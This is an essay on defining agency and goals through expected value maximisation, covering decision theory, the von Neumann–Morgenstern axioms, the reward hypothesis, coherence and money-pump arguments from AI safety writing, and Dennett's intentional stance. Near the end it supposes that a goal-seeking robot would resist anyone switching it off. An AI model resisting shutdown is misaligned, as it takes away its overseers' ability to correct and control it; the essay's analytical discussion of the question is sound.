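# Defining agency and goals through expected value maximisation

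## The idea that goals are what an agent expects to raise its value

Agency, in the broadest sense, is the capacity to act, and almost everything has it. Acid, for example, acts on metal, and the moon acts on the tides. Philosophers usually define an agent more narrowly, as a being that does things intentionally, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces back to Aristotle and Hume. According to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), researchers in artificial intelligence have for decades defined an intelligent agent as one that acts effectively and purposefully towards goals, and a rational agent as one that acts for the best expected outcome.

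On one account of agency, which draws on both traditions, a system is an agent if it selects its actions because it expects them to increase its value. Its goals are the outcomes whose value makes those actions worth taking. This account is appealing partly because it defines agents and goals together, using arithmetic that applies as readily to an animal or a machine as to a person. But "because", "expects", "its" and "value" all have more than one meaning, so a chess program or a worm may count as an agent on one reading and not on another.

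### Expected value

The arithmetic comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences bear on choice. An action is something the system can do in its present situation. An outcome is a way things may turn out afterwards, described fully enough to include whatever matters to the system. Beliefs enter as probabilities: for each action, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely each outcome is if the system takes that action. Value enters as a further number for each outcome, higher for better ones, and the rule that assigns these numbers is a utility function. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

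EV(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, and the sum runs over every outcome o. The same idea extends from single actions to policies. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets this out for mathematicians. It defines the situation as everything the agent has observed and done so far, and it assigns value to entire histories of the world. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value over the histories that might follow.

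A forager might have three options. It can stay where it is and eat the remaining food, which is worth 2. It can go to a near patch, where it is certain to find food worth 3. Or it can go to a far patch, which has a one-in-four chance of holding food worth 16 and otherwise holds nothing. The far patch has an expected value of ¼ × 16 + ¾ × 0 = 4, which is higher than the value of either certain option.

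The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If a full far patch were worth 10 instead of 16, the forager would still rank every outcome the same way, but the far patch's expected value would drop to 2.5 and the forager would choose the near patch. Decision theorists define the sizes through gambles. Suppose the forager is indifferent between getting the near patch for certain and taking a gamble with a 3-in-16 chance of a full far patch and otherwise nothing. Then the near patch's value is three sixteenths of the way from the value of nothing, 0, to the value of a full far patch, 16, and a value of 3 means only this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which illustrates the method with holiday destinations, adds that the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so we cannot tell from the numbers whether one creature's 3 is as good as another's.

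Suppose the forager goes to the near patch. It expects 3 there and 2 if it stays, so the trip raises its expected value without maximising it. If agency requires only an increase, the forager acted for food. If agency requires a maximum, either the forager made a mistake or these numbers do not represent how it values food. The second possibility is quite ordinary. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts, that each extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. If we replace each value with its square root, for example, staying comes to about 1.41, the near patch to 1.73 and the far patch to only 1, so the near patch is the best choice. Some theorists would go further and allow the forager to dislike risk as such. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to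 ends, but the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories (2022) lists risk-aversion among four major challenges to it, along with unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities.

A system can also maximise value without raising it. If both patches were poor, the forager would do best to stay put, but this would not raise value above its present level. Yet a hunter who waits in a hide is surely doing something for a reason. "Increase" therefore has to mean an increase over some alternative the system could have taken, rather than over its present state.

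Expected value also differs from actual value. A forager that chooses the far patch ends up with nothing three times in four, and would then have done better to stay, but it still acted to get food. An agent can also pursue a goal on the basis of a false belief. Levine imagines a drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address. Decision theorists sometimes calculate expected value using objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence would warrant, but the system's own probabilities are the relevant ones for explaining what it does. If the far patch really fills one time in twenty but the forager estimates one in four, it makes the trip because it expects a value of 4, even though the true expected value is 0.8.

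The idea of expecting an action to raise value is ambiguous in one more way, which the philosopher Robert Nozick showed in 1969 with a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would also take an open box holding $1,000. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it is full, so its expected payoff on that evidence is $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. But the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it indicates, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it causes. Talk of *increasing* value fits the causal reading better. The two readings agree for the forager, because its choice of patch is not evidence of where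 the food is.

Most of what the forager does has no value in itself. It walks to reach the patch, and it wants to reach the patch in order to eat. If the forager seeks eating for its own sake, eating is a final goal. Reaching the patch is an instrumental goal, valuable only because it leads to another outcome. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, reserves the word "goal" for valued situations that the agent believes will not, or may not, come about unless it intervenes. A forager may do much better in daylight, but sunrise is not one of its goals if it expects the sun to rise anyway. Pollock also counts a plan's bad side effects against it as execution costs. These include the tiredness from a long walk, even though the forager does not walk in order to get tired.

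### Two senses of "intentional"

That last distinction is between an agent's intention, which is what it aims at in acting, and the effects it merely foresees. Philosophers use the similar word "intentionality" for the property of being about something or directed at it. The forager's belief that the far patch may hold food is about the patch, but it is not an intention. The same is true of any hope or fear the forager has about the patch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two terms. "Intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere* and draws on a picture of the mind as a bow with arrows to aim at targets, but intentions are only one of many kinds of mental state that have a target in this sense.

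An account of goals needs both aboutness and aim. A goal is an outcome that has not happened and may never happen, whereas ordinary physical relations require both things to exist. Nobody can kick a ball that isn't there. Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that what distinguishes the mental is that a thought can have an object even when no such thing exists. A forager heading for a patch that burned down last week has a goal of this kind. But aboutness alone does not give a system goals, since a picture of a dog is about a dog and aims at nothing. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes a way to measure agency in AI systems, counts an action as intentional if it rests on mental states such as beliefs and desires. This definition includes both aboutness and aim, although a system could in principle have aboutness without aim.

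### From belief and desire to probability and utility

In the philosophy of action, to act is to do something for a reason. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe distinguished intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. Donald Davidson proposed in 1963 that such a reason has two parts, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (roughly, a desire) and a belief that this action is of that kind. What someone does may be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a person who switches on a light, and so alerts a burglar, does the first intentionally but not the second. Davidson added that the desire and the belief cause the action, and this view became the standard theory. Anscombe rejected it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains. O'Brien, in *Actions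 and questions*, calls Anscombe's alternative strikingly social because it starts from a question that people ask one another.

The causal view has to exclude movements that a desire and belief cause by accident. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. A calculation of expected value could cause a movement by the same kind of accident, so the "because" in the account has to mean that the calculation produced the action in the right way. Defenders of the causal view have found it very hard to say what the right way is, and no answer is generally accepted.

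Decision theory puts numbers on Davidson's pair of belief and desire. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, uses the example of someone who drinks from a mug because they want coffee and believe the mug contains it. In expected utility terms, the belief becomes a high probability that the mug contains coffee, and the desire becomes a higher utility for drinking coffee than for not drinking it. These numbers can settle choices that belief and desire alone leave open. If the forager wants food and believes that both patches may have some, we still can't tell which way it will walk. But a one-in-four chance of 16 has an expected value of 4, so the forager will choose it over a sure 3. David Lewis held in 1974 that decision theory is just our common-sense theory of persons in systematic form.

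Thoma thinks the match is much looser than that. An everyday explanation involves a simple desire, such as the desire to drink some coffee, whereas the preferences in a decision-theoretic model have to cover outcomes in every detail that might sway the choice, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when the drinker is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. People who drink coffee without much reflection hardly have attitudes this specific, even when they drink it intentionally and for a reason. Thoma concludes that the numbers are best taken as descriptions of a pattern of choices, from which an observer can then infer the simpler desires.

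Another objection is that explaining agency requires intention as well as belief and desire. Michael Bratman developed this view in the 1980s, and many philosophers of action now accept it. An intention commits the agent to a plan and shapes what it considers next. Someone who has settled on the far patch stops weighing the near one and starts thinking about the route. If Bratman is right, an account that replaces belief and desire with probability and utility may still have no counterpart for intention.

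### Three versions of the account

On the *behavioural version*, a system has a goal if treating it as a maximiser of expected value describes or predicts its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett similarly proposed ascribing beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields successful predictions. The behavioural version can apply widely because it does not require settling how a system thinks. As Thoma notes, researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. However, the test may be too easy to pass. The theorem behind measurable utility covers only preferences that meet certain consistency conditions, such as not being circular, but an observer who is free to attach value to the behaviour itself can assign the highest value to whatever the system does.

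Under the more demanding *mechanistic version*, a system has a goal only if something in it predicts outcomes, values them and selects actions accordingly. Two foragers might make the same trip to the far patch, one after comparing its three options and the other because a fixed reflex turns it towards a smell. Only the first would have a goal. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a similar position, treating the ability to model the consequences of alternative actions as the essential property of agency in both artificial and natural systems. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that treating probabilities and utilities as psychologically real is better for describing how people choose, though the behavioural reading remains indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. The mechanistic version is hard to apply because investigators must look inside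 the system and recognise a prediction or a valuation.

On the *own-good version*, a system has a goal only if the value it pursues is good or bad for the system itself. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues argued in 2009 that organisms as simple as bacteria are agents in a minimal sense, because they regulate their interactions with their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. Their goal is to stay alive, and they don't need to represent it internally. Artificial systems lack even this minimal agency because they do not maintain themselves through a metabolism. The three versions therefore can't be ranked from lenient to strict, since an organism that predicts nothing might pass the own-good test while a program that plans twenty moves ahead might fail it.

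### What the value might be

Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, so one outcome has more value for an agent than another if the agent prefers it. Preferences need not be selfish, so a parent who would die to save a child can be maximising expected utility. Older writers such as Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and the philosopher John Broome proposes that it measures objective betterness. The preference reading is the most flexible, but it makes the account rather uninformative. If preferring an outcome only means being disposed to choose it, then saying that an agent acted to satisfy its preferences adds little to saying that it did what it was disposed to do.

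In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the obvious candidate for value is reward, a number the system receives after each step and is trained to accumulate. Standard models assume that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some suitably designed reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes this assumption, called the reward hypothesis, as central to current theory in the field. Reinforcement learning researchers call this expected sum "value", so their term already includes the expectation, whereas decision theory assigns value to outcomes and then takes the expectation. A trained system may also have its own estimate of future reward, which can be wrong. A forager that has learned to expect a reward of 16 from a patch will set off for it even if the patch now pays nothing. Levine also cautions that a system trained on a reward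 often does not seek that reward once deployed.

An agent's value could be its survival, an idea with roots in biology. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which draws on the enactive school of cognitive science, holds that a system starts without specific values but with one basic value, the conservation of its own identity. A situation then has value to the extent that it affects whether the system, a fragile, self-sustaining process, can keep going. This gives "its value" a plain meaning, but it has more difficulty with the parent who dies for a child.

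The remaining candidate is the objective of whoever built or deployed the system. *Validity Is What You Need* describes commercial AI systems as agents *for* someone, which serve a purpose that is meaningful to somebody else and have none of their own. Levine says that believing a goal belongs solely to the human operator is an old reflex, correct for calculators and compilers, but thinks that ascribing goals to AI agents is an increasingly useful way to predict what they do. However, this applies the behavioural test, and someone who holds the own-good version will not accept useful predictions as evidence that the goals are the agent's own.

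An account of goals can even do without value, at least on the surface. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent has a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. Levine gives the example of a creature whose distribution sits almost entirely on a body temperature of 37°C. The creature finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. This approach differs only modestly from maximising expected value. If the utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the preferred distribution, then minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. Active inference adds a direct preference for actions that bring information.

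Most of these disputes grew out of thinking about people. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. Simple systems are therefore a good test of this account of goals, and each raises three questions: what value its actions are supposed to raise, whether the system itself expects anything or only the observer describing it does, and whose goal it is, if there is one.

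## A robot that only twitches: why every behaviour maximises something

Suppose someone feeds a long list of random numbers to a robot's motors, and the robot lies on the floor and twitches. An observer can describe this robot as a perfect maximiser of expected utility, even though it doesn't seem to want anything. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed this out in 2018. The observer only has to choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) discusses a version in which a history of the world has a value of 1 if the robot moves in each situation exactly as it really does, and 0 otherwise. The robot's behaviour is then certain to produce a history worth 1, the highest possible value.

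### One recipe for every behaviour

A case with two movements shows why the trick always works. The robot twitches left or right, then somebody may kick it, and then it twitches again. Its list makes it twitch left first, then left again if nobody has kicked it and right if somebody has. Of the eight possible histories, the observer gives a value of 1 to "left, no kick, left" and "left, kick, right", and 0 to the other six. If p is the probability of a kick, the robot's expected value is

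(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1 = 1

A robot that always twitched left would score only 1 − p, or 0.7 if the probability of a kick is 0.3. But a robot with the opposite list of movements would score 1 under a utility function that favours its own two histories. We can construct such a function for any behaviour, including that of a rock, a thermostat or a chess champion.

The probabilities don't matter either. The robot scores 1 whether the chance of a kick is 0.3 or 0.99, so it makes no difference what it believes, or whether it believes anything. The utility function alone explains the robot's behaviour, whereas the forager's trip to the far patch made sense only because the forager thought the patch might hold food.

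Other utility functions fit the robot equally well. Grace suggests that it might care about outcomes and happen to want the universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included. It might also be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case every policy is tied for best. Indifference also fits a robot that moves completely at random instead of following a list.

On the mechanistic version of the account, the robot has no goal, because nothing inside it predicts or values outcomes. It has no goal on the own-good version either, because no twitch is better for the robot than another. The example is a problem for the behavioural version. The observer's utility function describes the twitching perfectly, but the observer can't use it to predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing how the robot will move.

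### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utility functions have a better reputation than this because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate. The theorem has four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate with someone choosing between apples, bananas and chocolate:

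- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin of the same weight that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
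- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, there is a break-even probability at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble on A or C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the same order as the agent does.

The break-even probability fixes the sizes of the utilities, as the gamble on a full far patch did for the forager. Suppose someone likes apples best and chocolate least, and finds a banana exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate. On a scale from 0 for chocolate to 1 for an apple, the banana has a utility of 0.7. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such numbers to the words of a language, and the preference ordering the numbers express to the meaning of those words.

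This one measurement lets us predict other choices. We could offer the same person either a 90% chance of a banana or a 65% chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise. The first lottery has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the second has 0.65, so the person should take the second. If they don't, they have broken an axiom or changed their mind. Expected utility makes testable predictions in a case like this, where the outcomes are fixed in advance and we can offer the person any choice of lotteries.

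The theorem applies to preferences over all lotteries, but an observer of the twitching robot has only a record of which movements it made among those open to it. The robot never faced a choice between, say, a certain twitch to the left and a 70% chance of a twitch to the right, so the observer has to fill in the missing preferences. One way is to derive them from a utility function that favours the robot's actual movements. Those preferences satisfy all four axioms, because any preferences based on the expected value of a utility function do. The theorem therefore cannot rule out the trivial description of the robot as maximising that function.

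Even an observed choice may leave the preference unclear. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it. If they can't rank the two, they may still be unable to after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. The person has to pick something in either case, so a single choice of the album is compatible with preferring it, being indifferent or having a gap.

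For some purposes none of this matters. *Rational preference* (1996) points out that "utility" and "preference" have no single agreed meaning, and that the right interpretation depends on what one uses decision theory for. An adviser can ask a client which differences between outcomes they care about, but an observer deciding whether a robot has goals cannot assume that it has preferences.

### The reward hypothesis

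Reinforcement learning researchers usually work with a narrower kind of utility function, which might seem to exclude the observer's trick. Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

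A utility function over histories can easily be turned into a reward by making the reward for each step the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Researchers generally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues found that a Markov reward can express exactly those preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more.

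They call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a step that comes before either of them. The axiom is that putting t first shrinks the strength of the agent's preference between A and B by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends on t and not on what A and B are. In terms of utilities,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where t·A means t followed by A. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) is 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss. One gives either t followed by A, or B alone, and the other gives either t followed by B, or A alone. The two gambles offer the same chances of t, A and B, and differ only in which future t delays. The agent must not care.

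The Markov reward theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every later history h, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The main step of the proof is short. In the fifth axiom, let A be h and let B be the empty history, so that t·B is just t. Call the utility of that single step r(t). The axiom then becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula above.

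Suppose a robot has to cross a yard to charge its battery. Crossing has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. Charging has a reward of 10 at a strong socket and 5 at a weak one. Crossing and charging at the strong socket is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and doing the same at the weak one is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Crossing first shrinks the difference between the sockets from 5 to 4.5, a factor of 0.9, as the axiom requires. If there is also a weak socket where the robot already stands, using it is worth 5, so the robot should still cross the yard to the strong one.

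A Markov reward excludes some trivial descriptions. Suppose the twitching robot alternates between left and right while nothing it senses changes. With a fixed discount, if one twitch has a higher reward, repeating that twitch is best, and if both have the same reward, every pattern is equally good. No reward can therefore single out alternation. But if each twitch depends only on what the robot senses at that moment, a reward of 1 for the twitch it makes and 0 for any other still makes its behaviour optimal. The same reward works for the alternating robot if its observations include a clock.

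### Goals that no reward can express

The reward hypothesis counts the twitching robot as having a goal, but it excludes some things that look like perfectly good goals. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem that in every finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and its owner wants it to turn left in one and right in the other but doesn't mind which is which. Turning right in the second room must then earn more than turning left if the robot turns left in the first, and less if it turns right in the first. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't meet both conditions. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom.

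Other goals violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that some values may be incomparable. Someone may care about both happiness and justice but have no rate at which they would trade one for the other. A designer who writes a reward function for this person has to invent that rate.

Some goals limit one quantity while maximising another. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose a far patch yields 10 units of food at a risk of 4, a near patch yields 4 units at a risk of 1, and staying at home yields nothing at no risk. The budget is an average risk of 2. The near patch is better because the far patch is over budget. If each trip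 is instead combined with a 50% chance of staying at home, the far patch yields 5 units on average at an average risk of 2, which is within budget, while the near patch yields 2 units on average. The far patch is now better, and this reversal violates independence.

The animal does best by choosing at random. If it goes to the far patch a third of the time and to the near patch otherwise, it gets 6 units on average and uses its budget exactly. No reward could make such a mixture better than both of its parts, because the expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of theirs. Hamidi and Deacon think many biological drives are like this, since variables such as temperature have lethal limits and the animal needs to stay within them more than to maximise anything.

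Attitudes to risk also cause problems. In a 1953 example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so this pattern violates independence.

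Bowling and colleagues give a case in which a dislike of risk violates the fifth axiom instead. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it adds the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts three times the variance from the average should add the opposite, which scores 1, while always adding 1 scores 0.75. To add the opposite, it has to remember the first result, and a reward that depends only on the latest step can't give it a reason to do so.

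A defender of the reward hypothesis could answer that people who choose as Allais described are making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues do separate goals from the behaviour of those who pursue them, and they assume that a rational preference can express any goal. But this answer is much less convincing for the animal with a survival budget, which would be worse off by its own standard if it obeyed the axioms. Abel and colleagues recommend keeping reward as one language for goals among several. They also observe that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. A reward function can therefore define success in a task without settling whether the system performing it has a goal.

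### The argument from exploitation

Some writers on AI safety instead argue that agents lose out if they don't maximise expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky with the argument and describes an agent that starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three pence poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. According to the argument, any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to sure losses of this kind, and highly capable AI systems will not be open to them, so they will maximise expected utility.

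Shah objects that this conclusion, even if true, would not show that such systems pursue goals in any ordinary sense. The fruit trader's behaviour maximises expected utility if it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Grace gives the more familiar example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not tricked them, because they wanted the trip. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility under a suitable utility function, so we can't tell from the fact that an AI system does this whether it will behave like the robot or like a chess champion.

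Thornley rejects the argument at an earlier step. Writers often cite "coherence theorems" to support it, but Thornley checked these theorems and found none that links expected utility to sure losses in the way the argument requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than some alternative, and it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments for the individual axioms, which rest on further assumptions that may be false.

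The argument for completeness is an example. Suppose that an agent prefers an egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and can't rank either against the wedding album. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But nothing in its preferences forces it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. If the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, this rule protects it from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, without making it act against a preference.

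Thornley concludes that such an agent is safe from exploitation although no utility function represents its preferences. This is consistent with Shah's claim that some utility function fits any behaviour, because an observer can always invent a utility function that fits the agent's sequence of choices. No utility function represents the preferences themselves because they are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Bales, who wants only to predict what AI systems will do, suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness does succeed for that purpose.

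### Pressure towards coherence

Critics of Shah have mostly accepted his logic and disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. In the most developed reply, Grace argues that even though any behaviour maximises some utility function, not all behaviours are equally likely. Grace adds that an agent with real internal preferences that conflict has a reason to change, even when its behaviour looks coherent from outside.

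Grace imagines an automated assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by switching to evening-only access. It now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it prefers to save the user money and merely weighs cost inconsistently from one comparison to the next, that preference gives it a reason to change its policy. Its makers have a similar reason to correct it, and a rival assistant without the fault would have an advantage.

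Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on the whole, because an agent that sometimes works toward an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. An agent that values a red ball inconsistently will probably settle on a steady price rather than come to want one precise sequence of purchases for its own sake.

It is unclear how strong the pressure towards coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions under which an agent would reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences, stand to lose enough for the conflict to matter, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Humans have had a very long time to become coherent and still choose inconsistently in Allais's example.

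Bales is more sceptical about the benefits. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet they survive in ruthless markets. Most real exploitation works through force, fraud or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Exact maximisation over a detailed model of the world also takes more computation than any real system could perform. Bales notes too that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, the same to avoid a 1% risk, and the same again for any smaller risk. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales ends up with a weaker claim, that development will push capable systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet or where others could take advantage of them.

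Grace and Bales could both be right, since a real pressure can still be outweighed by others. But neither position helps the behavioural version of the account. Grace's pressure acts on preferences the agent already has, which its behaviour may not reveal. Grace accepts that the arguments may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, and a robot that plays back a list of random numbers seems to have none.

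### Restrictions that would give the definition content

The behavioural version must limit which utility functions an observer may use, or it will exclude nothing. Bales draws the same lesson for predictions about AI, and adds that the probabilities an observer may attribute to the system need limits too. Otherwise, a robot that rolls away from its charger could still count as seeking electricity, because an observer could say it believes the charger is in the other direction.

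One option is to limit what counts as an outcome, so that utility may depend only on the state of the world when the robot stops, and not on the movements that led there. An observer could still suggest that the twitching robot wants a flat battery, but this claim can now be tested, and it is false if the robot ignores movements that would drain the battery faster. The observer must also not be allowed to claim that the robot is indifferent to everything, since that would again fit any behaviour.

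However, a limit this strict would exclude a dancer, whose goal is a sequence of movements, and the traveller who ends up back at home. Broome's more flexible rule treats two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This would stop the fruit trader from claiming that a carrot at the second trade is a different good from a carrot at the first, unless the timing gives it a reason to care. But the rule needs a standard of reasonable preference, and expected utility theory doesn't supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) similarly concludes that the theory assumes a description of the outcomes captures everything relevant to the agent, so it can't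 judge whether the description is legitimate.

Another option is to penalise complexity. Suppose the robot sees a red or green light before each of twenty twitches, and each twitch may depend on all the lights so far. The robot could face about 2.1 million different situations, and the observer's utility function needs an entry for each. By contrast, the utility function "1 for each game of chess won" is very short and accounts for an enormous variety of moves. Bales thinks advanced AI systems may well have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute with.

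Simplicity alone isn't enough, because some aimless behaviour is simple too. A robot that always presses the button marked A maximises "1 for each press of A", which is hardly longer than the rule it follows. A goal should therefore be shorter than the best direct description of the behaviour. The goal of winning at chess meets this condition, but the goal of pressing A doesn't. The comparison also depends on the language used for the descriptions, since a concept that takes one word in one language may take a page in another.

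The most useful restriction is that the observer, after watching the system for a while, must name its goal and use it to predict what the system will do when circumstances change. Two of the observer's tables can agree on the robot's first hundred twitches and disagree about the next one, so fitting those twitches is no reason to trust either. If a robot really wanted to twitch as much as possible, an observer could predict that it would look for a charger when its battery ran low and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The robot with the list of random numbers will do neither.

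Psychologists already test animals this way. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it had the goal of reaching water. If it keeps going there, they attribute the behaviour to habit. A graded measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, scores how much a supposed goal helps an observer predict what a system does.

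## A mouse and a piece of cheese: measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which. It goes to the cheese eight times in ten. Most people would say that it wants the cheese. Daniel Dennett's reason for saying so is that supposing the mouse wants cheese is a good way to predict where it will go. This reason doesn't depend on what is inside the mouse's head.

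### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace the currents in its circuits and may know nothing about its program, but can still expect it to take an undefended queen.

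According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, something counts as an intentional system if the most efficient way to predict its behaviour successfully is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it "really" has them. The twitching robot fails this test because the utility function that fits its behaviour cannot be used to predict what it will do.

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman's husband phones to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. A Martian must calculate every turn of the wheel and every touch of the brakes to make the same prediction, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian. The prediction would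 still have come true if the husband had used another road or another shop. A Martian who knew only the physics would miss this pattern, which Dennett regards as perfectly real.

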